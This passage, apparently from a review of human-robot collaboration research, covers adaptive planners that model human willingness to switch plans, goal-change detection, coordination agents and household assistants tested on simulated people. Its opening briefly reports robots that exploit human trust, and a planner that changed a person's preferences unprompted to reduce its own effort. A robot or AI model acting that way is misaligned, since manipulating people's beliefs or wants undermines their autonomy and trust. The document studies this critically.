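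A robot can also exploit people's trust. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider robots that plan around people taking their actions at face value. This may work until people notice, and then they may also stop believing honest signals.

A robot that plans with a model of human learning can change what people want as well as what they know, even when it is designed to help. Tian and colleagues simulated a robot that helped someone put an object in one of three trays when only one had room. They rewarded the robot for completing the task with little intervention, and didn't tell it to change the person's mind. The robot still changed the person's mind by pushing harder at the start, because this reduced the help it had to give later. The person would probably have approved, because the robot had correct information that the person had missed. But the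 planner would behave the same way if the robot were wrong about which tray was free.

If a robot can change what someone wants, it is also unclear whether designers should judge the result by what the person wanted before or wants afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible standards and finds that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A driver who has learned to give way to a pushy car may no longer mind doing so. The car has then done nothing wrong by the driver's current preferences, although the same driver might have objected strongly a month earlier.

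## Carrying, cooking and painting with a robot partner

People and robots competed for space in the repeated road encounters and the tower-building study, whereas partners in a shared task usually need the same result. Partners can still disagree about how to reach it, and either can change. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time while working together. Roboticists also call this mutual adaptation. It complicates planning because the person may be changing in response to the robot modelling them.

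### Which way round the table goes

A person and a mobile robot are carrying a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor can detect the exit, but the person may not know this. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't turn.

Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, assumes that people have limited memory and respond only to the last few steps. If the robot is following a different plan, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. Nikolaidis calls α the person's adaptability. The robot considers five possible values, from 0 (never switches) to 1 (switches immediately), and updates its belief whenever the two disagree:

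P(α | person insists) ∝ (1 − α) × P(α)

If all five values are equally likely at first, the average is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 after the person insists once and to 0.17 after they insist twice. Their first push doesn't count, because they haven't yet seen what the robot will do.

Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on how much better its plan is. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration (2017)*, a follow-up with the same task, the better orientation is worth 20 and the other 15, and each lost step reduces the value by 10%. Giving way now is worth 15. Insisting once more is worth 20 if the person switches, or 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 if they don't and the robot then gives way.

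| Times the person has insisted | Average α | Value of insisting once more | Value of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 16.8 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 15.1 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 14.6 | 15 |

In this example, the robot gives way after two refusals. The real planner looks further ahead but behaves similarly, leading people who seem willing to switch and following those who don't.

This is a feedback-updated model because the planner treats the person's action both as a response to the robot and as information about how they will respond later. But α stays constant throughout the task, and the designers supply both plans and decide which is better.

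In an online study, 69 participants watched videos of the task and clicked buttons to turn the table. Nikolaidis encouraged them to choose the worse orientation by starting the table slightly turned towards it, and excluded anyone who chose the better one. One robot used the adaptive planner, and another always insisted on the better orientation. A third learned the person's preference by cross-training, in which the person and robot temporarily swap roles.

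With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants switched to the better orientation, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Participants also rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048). Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between those two robots, perhaps because the interaction was so short. Disagreement might have been much less tolerable if participants had been holding a heavy table while the robot pushed the other way.

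### Following, insisting or adapting

When a person and robot disagree about how to move a table, it stays still, so the robot may need to give way even if its planner is rewarded only for finishing the task. A robot arm controlled with a joystick can ignore the person's input and finish anyway. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for each step in which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the person's.

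The better goal is worth 11 and the other 10, and each full step of disagreement subtracts 0.32, so just over three steps would cancel the better goal's advantage. The planner must also infer the person's goal from noisy joystick movements, so it keeps a joint belief over the current goal and α. The person's goal can change during the task, with a probability that depends on α and on how clearly the robot's movement indicates another goal.

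Fifty-one people used a real arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. This represented a case where the robot knows something the person doesn't, for example that one bottle is too heavy. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots:

| Robot | Team performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
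| Always insisted | Best | Lower than with the adaptive robot (p = 0.010) |
| Adapted to the person's willingness | In between (p ≤ 0.001 against each) | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always followed | Worst | No significant difference from the adaptive robot |

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people took the better bottle in the last trial. With the robot that followed, 15 of 17 took their original choice every time.

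The experiment's design partly determines how the robots rank. A robot that always goes for the goal the researchers reward most must score highest, and one that follows people who have chosen the other goal must score poorly. The more useful finding is that the adaptive robot changed many people's choices, and their trust in it was not detectably lower than trust in a robot that simply followed them.

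The comparison with the insisting robot is harder to interpret because the researchers warned people in the other two groups that "the robot has a mind of its own", but don't report warning the group whose robot always insisted. Surprise may explain some of that group's lower trust.

If the robot is wrong about which bottle is better, the same planner will lead willing people to the worse one. The experiments don't test this case, which matters most for people who defer readily. A robot that always follows the person is safer when its designers can't be confident that its plan is better.

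### Does willingness to adapt last?

Nikolaidis expected stubborn participants to become more willing to follow the robot once they had seen it give way. In a test with 43 people, the stubborn participants' trust rose during the first part of the experiment (p < 0.001), but only 13% of them switched in the second part. They had already completed the task their own way and had become more confident in their ability to do it. Everyone who had switched in the first part kept to the better plan.

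People were more likely to adapt at the start if they trusted the robot more and had less confidence in themselves. This suggests that α describes a person's relationship to a particular robot and task as much as a stable trait. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass a robot in a corridor. Of those who had adapted in the first task, 50% adapted in the second, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Adapting in the first task was a significant predictor of adapting in the second but explained only about 12% of the variation, so a robot could use an estimate of α from one task only as a starting point in another.

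*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* separately estimates how likely people are to follow a spoken command and how likely they are to adapt after a silent disagreement. In an online experiment with 151 people, 60% switched direction when the robot could only act, and 100% switched when it could also tell them which way to turn the table. Trust ratings for the two robots were statistically equivalent.

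A third robot could say that it knew the best way of doing the task. With this robot, 79% of people switched, which wasn't significantly more than with the silent one. The researchers also couldn't show that it kept the same level of trust. Telling people what to do seems to have worked better than claiming to know best. When people can hear and understand the robot, a short command may therefore achieve more than a better estimate of α.

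### A cook who changes recipe

The table planner assumes that people change their plans because of the robot, but people also change them for other reasons. Someone may start making a smoothie, find that there isn't enough fruit, and make a parfait instead.

Bayesian goal inference can be very slow to detect a change of goal if it assumes that the goal never changes. Suppose the robot considers two recipes, A and B, and each action is four times as likely under one as under the other. After ten actions that favour A, the odds in favour of A are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the person then switches to B, each new action divides the odds by four, so it takes ten actions to return to even odds.

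The belief recovers much faster if the robot allows a 5% chance of a switch before each action:

P(A before the next action) = 0.95 × P(A now) + 0.05 × P(B now)

The robot then applies Bayes' rule as usual, and the probability of A levels off at about 98%, no matter how many actions support it.

| Actions since the switch to B | P(B) if the goal is assumed constant | P(B) with a 5% chance of switching |
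|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The drone's planner used the same method when it let β change over time. The update is still passive, because the person's actions cannot add a recipe or change the 5%.

Forgetting has two drawbacks. The first is false alarms. If each action points to the right recipe 80% of the time, two misleading actions in a row are enough to make the robot favour the wrong recipe. In a 28-step recipe, this happens at least once about 60% of the time, even if the person never changes their mind.

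The second drawback arises when actions are uninformative. If the person spends ten steps chopping fruit that both recipes need, the probability of A falls from 98% to 67%, although the person has done nothing to suggest a change. Many recipes share steps, so this would happen often in a kitchen.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) assumes a fixed chance that the person will switch intention. This suits the task, in which a person lines up four pairs of connectors in any order and a robot arm presses each pair together. The person's goal changes after each part, so if the robot's belief settled permanently on one part, it would be wrong within seconds. The planner also tracks whether the person wants to work undisturbed or to guide the arm by hand after a failed attempt. This higher-level intention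 should change less often, so it has a lower chance of switching.

In a small pilot study, the arm left an average of 1.2 failures when it could only work alongside the person, and none when it could recognise that the person wanted to guide it. People applied an average force of 0.48 newtons to the arm that could recognise this, compared with 5.51 newtons when they guided the arm throughout. Guiding it throughout was faster, taking 35 seconds instead of 97, but the researchers had limited the arm's speed when it moved by itself.

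### Deciding which past steps still matter

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that helps a person cook and tries to detect explicitly when their goal changes, instead of gradually forgetting everything. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many possible orders of steps for each. It keeps up to three sets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds each new action to every set. If none of the sets still fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the person has probably changed their mind.

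It then has to decide which earlier actions are still relevant. It drops the ones that appear in the fewest recipes first, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. Fetching yogurt is likely to be kept because many dishes use it, while switching on the blender is more likely to be dropped.

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next step will help reveal which recipe they are making. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether the person is making a smoothie or a parfait. Both need yogurt, but only the smoothie needs the blender. Fetching the yogurt helps with either recipe and leaves the person to do something that distinguishes them. The planner counts how many plausible recipes each action would help, and looks three steps ahead along the five most likely options at each step. Each decision takes 2 to 5 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

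The researchers tested the method with three kinds of simulated partner. One kept the same goal, one switched goals once at a random point, and one switched once and also made mistakes in 10% of steps. The researchers ran each of the 870 ordered pairs of different recipes three times. An error-free run took an average of 28.7 steps.

The first of the three baselines, recursive Bayesian inference, allows the goal to change, as in the worked example, but uses only a short history and doesn't act to learn more. The second uses an information-gain bonus like the one for probing distracted drivers. The third steers the person towards critical decision points, where different recipes call for different next actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) develop this third method further in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, but still assume that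 nobody changes goal partway through.

When the simulated partner kept the same goal, the new method and recursive Bayesian inference both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task, so explicit detection helped little on this measure. When the partner switched goals, the new method settled on the right recipe earlier than all three baselines and guessed correctly more often. It also added few unnecessary steps with each of the three partners.

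The new method's advantage over the last two baselines is unsurprising, since neither was designed for changing goals. The comparison with recursive Bayesian inference is more informative, but that baseline neither remembers as much of the past nor acts to obtain better evidence, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

In the physical demonstration, one of the researchers played the cook, starting a berry smoothie and then switching to a fruit parfait. The cook took the same initial actions and switched at the same moment with each method. The new method detected the change when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian method had difficulty detecting it until the final step. The robot's prediction counted as correct if the right recipe was among its top three guesses. The demonstration covered only one pair of recipes, and a researcher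 who knows what the robot can detect is an unusually cooperative partner.

The cook also said each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. The two took strict turns, neither could wait, and no action could be repeated. These restrictions remove much of the ambiguity of a real kitchen, where a pause may mean that someone is thinking or has left the room.

This model is feedback-updated in two ways. The robot uses the person's actions to test whether their history still fits a recipe, and it plans so that those actions will be informative. But the list of recipes remains fixed. If someone invents a dish that isn't on it, the robot will eventually find that no recipe fits and mistake this for a switch to another recipe on the list.

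### Making room for the painter

In factory work, the goal may be the same every time while people differ in how they reach it. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) built a planner that learns where a particular person moves and how long they take, then uses both to plan the next round.

The test task was to paint a workpiece. The person opened a vise and secured the piece in it, while the robot moved paint from a left and a right tray into a mixing bowl. Either of them could do the final brushing. If the person secured the piece with their left hand, the robot could get in the way by using the left tray at the same time. The robot had to choose the order of the trays before it could see which hand the person would use, so it couldn't rely on reacting within a round to avoid this conflict.

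For each human task, the planner stores a map of how close the robot would come to the person at each position:

closeness = exp(−c × distance to the nearest point on the person's path)

Here c sets how quickly the value falls with distance. If c is 5 per metre, a position 10 centimetres from the path has a value of 0.61 and one 50 centimetres away has a value of 0.08. Suppose a position near the left tray is 10 centimetres from the path of left-handed people and 50 centimetres from that of right-handed people. If earlier participants were evenly split, the robot starts with an average of about 0.35. With a left-handed partner, Bayesian updates move this average towards 0.61 over several rounds.

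The planner also keeps an average and a variance for how long the person takes on each task. Suppose brushing takes the robot 25 seconds and a typical person 20, so the person brushes in the first round, but takes 32 seconds. If the starting estimate counts as much as one observation, the new average is 26 seconds, and the robot should brush next time, other things being equal.

Once the robot takes over the brushing, though, it has no way to notice if the person gets faster. The planner can therefore include a bonus for varied assignments in early rounds, which gives it more chances to learn. It then searches for the schedule and movements with the lowest total of finishing time, weighted closeness and this bonus. The weight on closeness determines how cautious the robot is before it knows the person, as Cuellar and colleagues illustrate with someone who uses their left hand:

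| Weight on closeness | First round | After learning the person's habits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May get in the person's way | Uses the left tray first, before the person secures the piece |
| 25 | Takes a longer path around the person | The same |
| 85 | Waits while the person secures the piece | The same |

Learning saves time for a cautious robot and helps a less cautious one stay farther from the person. If the task requires the right tray first, the robot can't change the order, so it learns to take a longer path around the person.

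### Thirty-two painters

Thirty-two people aged 18 to 35 each did seven rounds with four systems. One adapted in both space and time, one only in space, one only in time, and one not at all. The researchers varied the order of the systems between participants and compared the first round with the average of the last three.

| Outcome | Learning where people move | Learning how long they take |
|---|---|---|
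| Main objective measure | Lower closeness cost (p < 0.001) | Lower time cost (p < 0.005) |
| Preference ranking | Higher (p < 0.005) | No significant benefit reported |

Participants also rated the spatially adaptive systems higher for working fluently and improving over time, and said those robots got in their way less (p < 0.05 for each). The planner minimises the closeness and time measures, so the reductions in them mainly show that it learned successfully. The rankings are stronger evidence that the learning mattered to people. Participants seem to have cared more about having room to work than about dividing the work efficiently.

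But the researchers had trained everyone beforehand, usually for 5 to 8 rounds, until they performed consistently. They told half to secure the piece with their left hand and half with their right, and trained half to brush quickly and half slowly. This made the differences between people clear and kept each person's habits stable, which suits a planner that assumes consistent behaviour. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or reactions to the robot could change those habits.

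Results from a simulated object-fetching task suggest that a robot doesn't always need to adapt to both the spatial and temporal habits of its partner. Adapting to both produced better plans than spatial adaptation alone for three of four simulated people, and better plans than temporal adaptation alone for two.

### Moving faster because the robot is precise

In the painting study, the person's habits stayed the same while the robot adapted. *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation* (van Hall, Haninger and Peternel, 2026) considers a task in which the robot's help should change how the person moves. A person and a robot arm lower a part towards a work surface together. The robot controls the height, so the part can't hit the surface, and the person chooses where on the surface to put it. Someone who no longer has to worry about overshooting can move faster, and the robot then has to keep up.

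Their planner uses Fitts' law, a standard formula for the trade-off between speed and accuracy:

movement time = a + b × log₂(distance / target width + 1)

For a 45-centimetre movement to a target 10 centimetres wide, the logarithm is 2.46. With the planner's starting values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.35 seconds, the predicted time is 1.16 seconds. After each movement, the robot compares the prediction with the actual time and adjusts a and b. A forgetting factor gives recent movements more weight. At a factor of 0.9, a movement from ten trials ago counts 35% as much as the latest one, while at 0.5 it counts for almost nothing.

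One participant made 15 movements without help and 15 with the robot. After these trials, the predicted time for a typical movement was 1.30 seconds without help and 0.70 seconds with it, a 46% reduction. One person's results can't show how well this works for others, but they are consistent with people speeding up when a robot handles the risky part of a movement.

The comparison doesn't show that re-estimating the trade-off was what helped, because it was with an arm that gave no assistance rather than one that assisted using the original values of a and b. The robot also pushed the part along its planned path with high stiffness, so when it planned a shorter movement, the person would tend to finish sooner, which made the next estimate shorter. Some of the measured change may therefore reflect the robot's own timing. The two parameters are also hard to separate because all the movements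 were of similar difficulty. The estimate of a fell by 41%, although a mainly represents reaction time and should have stayed roughly constant.

### When updating gets in the way

Nikolaidis saw harmful updating in a pilot version of the table study. The robot remembered only one previous step, and in 23% of cases it and the person kept switching plans at the same time, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor.

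The short memory made this worse. Suppose the person insists on their own plan and the robot gives way, but the person switches to the robot's plan at the same moment. They still disagree, so the person goes back to their original plan. The robot has just adopted that plan, so it counts the return as adaptation and raises its estimate of α. It then insists on its own plan with someone who was probably stubborn all along. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With a memory of three steps, the robot could detect that the person had returned to their earlier plan, and Nikolaidis used this version in the main study.

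A robot can also update its belief often without acting on every change. Huang and colleagues' system estimates 30 times a second which part the person is working on. But the robot treats a part as in progress only after its probability has stayed above 80% for 1.5 seconds, and treats the person as finished only when that probability drops below 25%. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the robot from starting and stopping whenever the person's hand drifts towards another part. These rules also make the robot slower to respond to a real change.

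People may also dislike adaptations that are correct. Participants in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots (2024)* found working with a robot that adjusted its movements to them less stressful, but said its slowing down could hold them back if they had to work faster. Whether people can predict these adjustments may matter as much as the adjustments themselves, but the researchers didn't directly study this.

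For some shared tasks, a fixed model or a simple reaction is probably enough. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying (2025)* describes a humanoid robot that helps people carry boxes, carts and stretchers by responding to the forces they apply. When the person pushes in a new direction, the robot follows, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of how willing they are to adapt. The robot that always followed the joystick kept people's trust, and would have been a reasonable choice if the two bottles had been equally good.

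Updating the model of the person seems most useful when the robot must commit before it can see what the person will do, as with the paint trays, or when old evidence would otherwise keep it on the wrong task. Even then, a person who is learning the robot's routine may find the robot harder to work with if that routine changes every round. The painting study couldn't test this properly because its participants had settled into their own habits before they met the robot.

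## Robot assistants trained and tested on simulated people

A robot that helps in someone's home would have to learn that person's habits over weeks or months, and its mistakes would change the home it is learning about. Experiments that long with real people are expensive and can be risky, so researchers often train and test such robots on simulated people. A simulated person is a model of human behaviour, with goals and response rules that designers chose or learned from data. Any error in the model can affect both what the robot learns and how well it appears to perform in tests.

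### Agents that cook with copies of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study how well AI agents work with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points, which they share. The researchers designed five kitchens, including some where the cooks easily block each other and one where neither can make a soup alone.

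One agent learned by self-play, meaning trial and error with a copy of itself as the other cook. Another learned with a small population of agents. A third learned by trial and error with a partner trained to imitate people, a method called behaviour cloning. To make this clone, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and used half of the games to train a network to imitate what people do in each situation. The clone is a fixed model because it responds to where everything is in the kitchen but never changes how it responds.

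The researchers tested all three agents with a second clone, trained on the other half of the games. The self-play agent and the one from the population each scored very well when paired with itself but far worse with this clone. The agent that had learned with the first clone did much better with the second.

Self-play agents act as if their partner plays as they do. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so when a person started filling the bottom one, they waited for a soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually planned for movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a clone learned to use both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

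Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the population (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had removed games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With these games included, its advantage over the self-play agent was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

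The benefit was also smaller than it was with the second clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, for example by keeping out of the way of an agent that always took the same route to deliver a soup. The agent trained with a clone couldn't learn to take advantage of such adaptation, because its training partner never adapted to it.

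### Human behaviour, or just more variety?

The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations during training. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea without human data. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, then paired them with each other. In a second version, each agent still trained only with itself, but its training games began from situations that had arisen when different agents played together.

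| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with itself | Ordinary training, with a stranger | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, agents did about as well with strangers as with themselves, even after ordinary training. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with new partners mostly because they reach unfamiliar situations, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of coordination. The results in Forced Coordination fit this explanation best. In Coordination Ring, agents still scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves, so unfamiliar situations may not be the whole explanation. The strangers were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much realistic human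 behaviour adds when the partner is a person. Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game hides information from the players, who in some kitchens must work out signals during play.

Carroll and colleagues had also wondered whether self-play would work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work found that it does, and they vary the partners as well. Their agent learned in computer-generated kitchens with six self-play partners, each saved at early, middle and late stages of training, so some versions were much less skilled than others. The agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does.

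In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than five alternatives, although it had never trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. As a game went on, its internal state increasingly reflected how skilled its partner was, and in some situations it acted on this. It added an onion to the nearest pot and left the rest to a well-trained partner, but tended to finish filling another pot itself when its partner was less trained.

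The agent's memory changes during a game while its network stays fixed, so it can respond differently to different people without retraining. Its hypothesis space is roughly the range of partners it trained with, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of those partners and kitchens limits the agent.

### How real cooks differ from simulated ones

Tests with cloned partners can miss much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) finds that clones reproduce only some of the ways people divide the work of filling pots and delivering soups. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), human–AI teams in a 40-person study generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents.

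A team's score can also fail to reflect changes in how people behave. In a study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI cook tended to deliver the dishes themselves rather than put onions in pots, with no visible change in the team's score.

People's unusual choices can also mislead a robot about their abilities. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes an agent that infers what its partner can do. It simulates the best joint plan for each possible set of abilities and looks for the closest match to what happened. This can work well when the partner plans the same way, but in 225 *Overcooked* games from 15 people, the human partner often did something quite different from the best plan. Someone who never uses a particular pot may be unable to reach it, or may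 just prefer another. The estimates improved substantially when Tisnikar and colleagues compared each game with a variety of plausible plans instead of only the best one.

### A household robot that nobody instructs

In *Overcooked*, the agent knows that both cooks want to deliver soup. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, consider a household robot that does not know what the person wants. They distinguish three levels of assistance. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how they will pursue it, a collaborative robot knows only the goal, and a robot giving unprompted assistance must infer both from what it has seen the person do. Unprompted assistance should also count as helpful only if the person is better off than they would have been without it, after subtracting any extra work the robot causes.

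Robots at the third level were tested in three simulated households over several weeks. The daily routines came from a dataset based on patterns people had described online, and every action moved an object from one place to another. For example, a robot could help by putting the cereal bowl on the table before breakfast.

Each robot worked with two kinds of simulated person. The scripted person kept to the recorded routine, skipping any move the robot had already made. If the robot had put an object in the wrong place, they fetched it from there at the usual time. The reactive person also followed the routine, but a language model decided how they responded to unexpected robot actions. They could leave the object where it was, put it back, or take it straight to where they would need it.

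Patel and Chernova report two measures, both as a percentage of the moves the person would have made alone:

net moves saved = moves the person could skip − extra moves to undo the robot's actions

disturbed moves = moves the person still made, but from the wrong place because of the robot

Suppose someone normally makes 100 moves a day. The robot makes 30 of them correctly, leaves 10 other objects in the wrong place, and moves 20 objects that the person doesn't need that day. With the scripted person, the saving is 30% and the disturbance is 10%, and the 20 unneeded moves affect neither figure. If a reactive person puts 15 of those objects back, the net saving falls to 15%.

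| Robot | Net saved, scripted person | Net saved, reactive person | Disturbed, scripted person | Disturbed, reactive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (Patel and Chernova's robot) | 30.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% | 11.8% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% | 48.3% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% | 25.2% | 62.1% |
| Robot that knows the next moves | 51.3% | 44.4% | 8.8% | 8.2% |

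SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier systems that predict where objects will go next. With the scripted person, STREAK appears to save a fifth of the work, but that person never puts anything back, so the net saving can't fall below zero however many pointless moves the robot makes. With the reactive person, STREAK creates about 160 extra moves for every 100 the person would have made alone, even though the researchers limited it to two actions per time step in that test. STREAK disturbs fewer moves with the reactive person, probably because that person has already put many of the objects back.

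GAP does better partly because it learns from rejection. A language model groups the person's past moves into activities, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and the robot learns the usual order and timing of the moves in each one. The robot tracks the current activity and predicts the next. If the person undoes one of the robot's moves, the robot becomes less confident in the hypotheses behind that move and temporarily avoids repeating it. It also learns over several days which placements the person tends to keep.

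GAP is a feedback-updated model. Unusually, its language model can add, merge or rename activities as it receives more data about the person's routine. Unlike the cooking robot, which has a fixed list of recipes, GAP could eventually give an invented dish its own entry, but only after observing someone make it.

### Learning one person's habits over several days

The simulated people in that study mostly kept to recorded routines, but *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the routines too. Each simulated person has a written profile and scores for five personality traits. Every hour from 9 am to 9 pm, the language model chooses an activity for them based on their profile, the home and what they did earlier that day. It then divides the activity into three or five smaller tasks.

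The robot watches the first task and guesses how to help with the rest. If it sees someone start stretching, it might bring a yoga mat. At the end of the day, the simulated person tells the robot which of its guesses would have been useful and why. The robot uses this feedback to revise its own description of the person and to retrain two classifiers, which predict whether a proposed activity or task suits this person at this time of day.

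In some tests the robot spent five days with one person, and in others it rotated among three people over nine days. Ma and colleagues then repeated the tests with six real participants. Participants first recorded what they intended to do each hour for five days, and the robot tried to help with those routines. In a separate short session, participants took the place of the language model and chose what to do themselves. The table gives success rates on the last day, from 0 to 1.

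| Situation | Simulated people | Recorded real routines | Real people in a short session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one home | 0.505 | 0.498 | 0.488 |
| One person, a new home each day | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| Three people in turn, one home | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.431 |
| Three people in turn, three homes | 0.344 | 0.322 | 0.349 |

When Ma and colleagues stopped the robot from inferring personal traits, its score with simulated people fell slightly, to 0.481, with one person in one home, but dropped to 0.239 with three people in the same home. Knowing people's traits seems to matter most when the robot has to tell them apart.

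In the short sessions, real people were sometimes slightly easier to help than simulated ones. Ma and colleagues discussed this with the participants and suggest that it happened because the participants were describing a typical week from memory. Someone who usually exercises at 11 am will probably say so for every day of an imagined week. In a real week, they might skip it because of the weather, their mood or a change of plan, and the recorded routines include such changes. The remembered routines were more regular, so the robot could learn them faster.

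The differences may be due to chance, since they are at most 0.027 and there were only six participants. But the explanation is plausible, and it means a short session with real people can be a less realistic test of long-term habits than a recording or a good simulation. Participants also typed their answers and chose objects and movements from lists the system offered, which made unexpected behaviour less likely.

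Ma and colleagues also checked how closely the simulated people matched real ones. When they gave the language model a real participant's traits, the routine it generated had a similarity of 0.81 to that participant's recorded one, compared with 0.52 when they mismatched routines and participants. This supports using the model to generate plausible days, but it is weaker evidence of how people react to a robot, because the robot's help doesn't seem to change the simulated person's routine, even though the person's feedback changes the robot.

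### Testing a planner on its own assumptions

A planner will look good if it is tested on people simulated with its own model of human behaviour. Suppose a robot's model predicts that someone makes coffee on 80% of mornings. Putting out a mug in advance saves the person one move if they make coffee and adds one if they don't. In tests on people simulated with the same model, the robot saves an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 moves each morning. If real people make coffee on 45% of mornings, it adds an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 moves. Simulating a million mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6, but wouldn't show that the 80% was wrong.

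A test on simulated people who follow the planner's own model can still show whether the planner uses that model well and runs fast enough. The test in which a car influenced simulated drivers to give way had the same limitation, because the drivers followed the game-theoretic model that the car used to predict them.

Carroll and colleagues gave a planner the exact clone that would be its partner in the test, and it did well. When they gave it the other clone, the planner and its partner often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game. Both clones came from recordings of the same group of people playing the same game, so the difference that made the planner fail is probably much smaller than the difference between a clone and a real person. The failure was especially severe because neither the planner nor the clones ever acted randomly, which could have broken the loop.

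In COOPERA, the simulated people and the robot used language models from the same family, Llama. When Ma and colleagues gave the robot a different model, its score fell in all four situations, for example from 0.439 to 0.362 with three people in one home. Part of the original score may therefore have come from the robot and the simulated people describing daily life in similar ways. The replacement model was also smaller, though, so it may just have been less capable.

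GAP and the simulated reactive person in its tests also used the same language model, GPT-4o mini. But the robot that relied on this model alone did worst with the reactive person, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee a good result. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model might do much better on its own.

Studies of software agents give more direct evidence about language models as stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another and rarely frustrated or unclear, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate on a shop's customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on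 which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the error.

These were text conversations, and a household robot may face different problems. But someone who is tired of finding their cereal bowl in the wrong place may switch the robot off. The reactive person in Patel and Chernova's study can't do that, and can't use the time the robot saves to take up a new activity. They are told to minimise effort, and they know every move they will make in the next two hours.

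### Replayed, scripted, reactive and real people

| Person in the test | What the test can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | Whether the robot's predictions match what people did without it | Any effect of the robot on the person or the home |
| Scripted person | Whether the robot copes with the results of its own actions, such as objects it has moved | Deliberate responses, such as putting things back |
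| Reactive simulated person | Whether the robot's mistakes and the person's responses make each other worse | Responses that the designers didn't allow for |
| Real person, short session | Responses that nobody programmed, and what the person thinks of the robot | Habits and responses that develop over weeks |

The cloned cook is a simple reactive model of a person, but it never learns. The replayed walks used in the drone tests belong in the first row.

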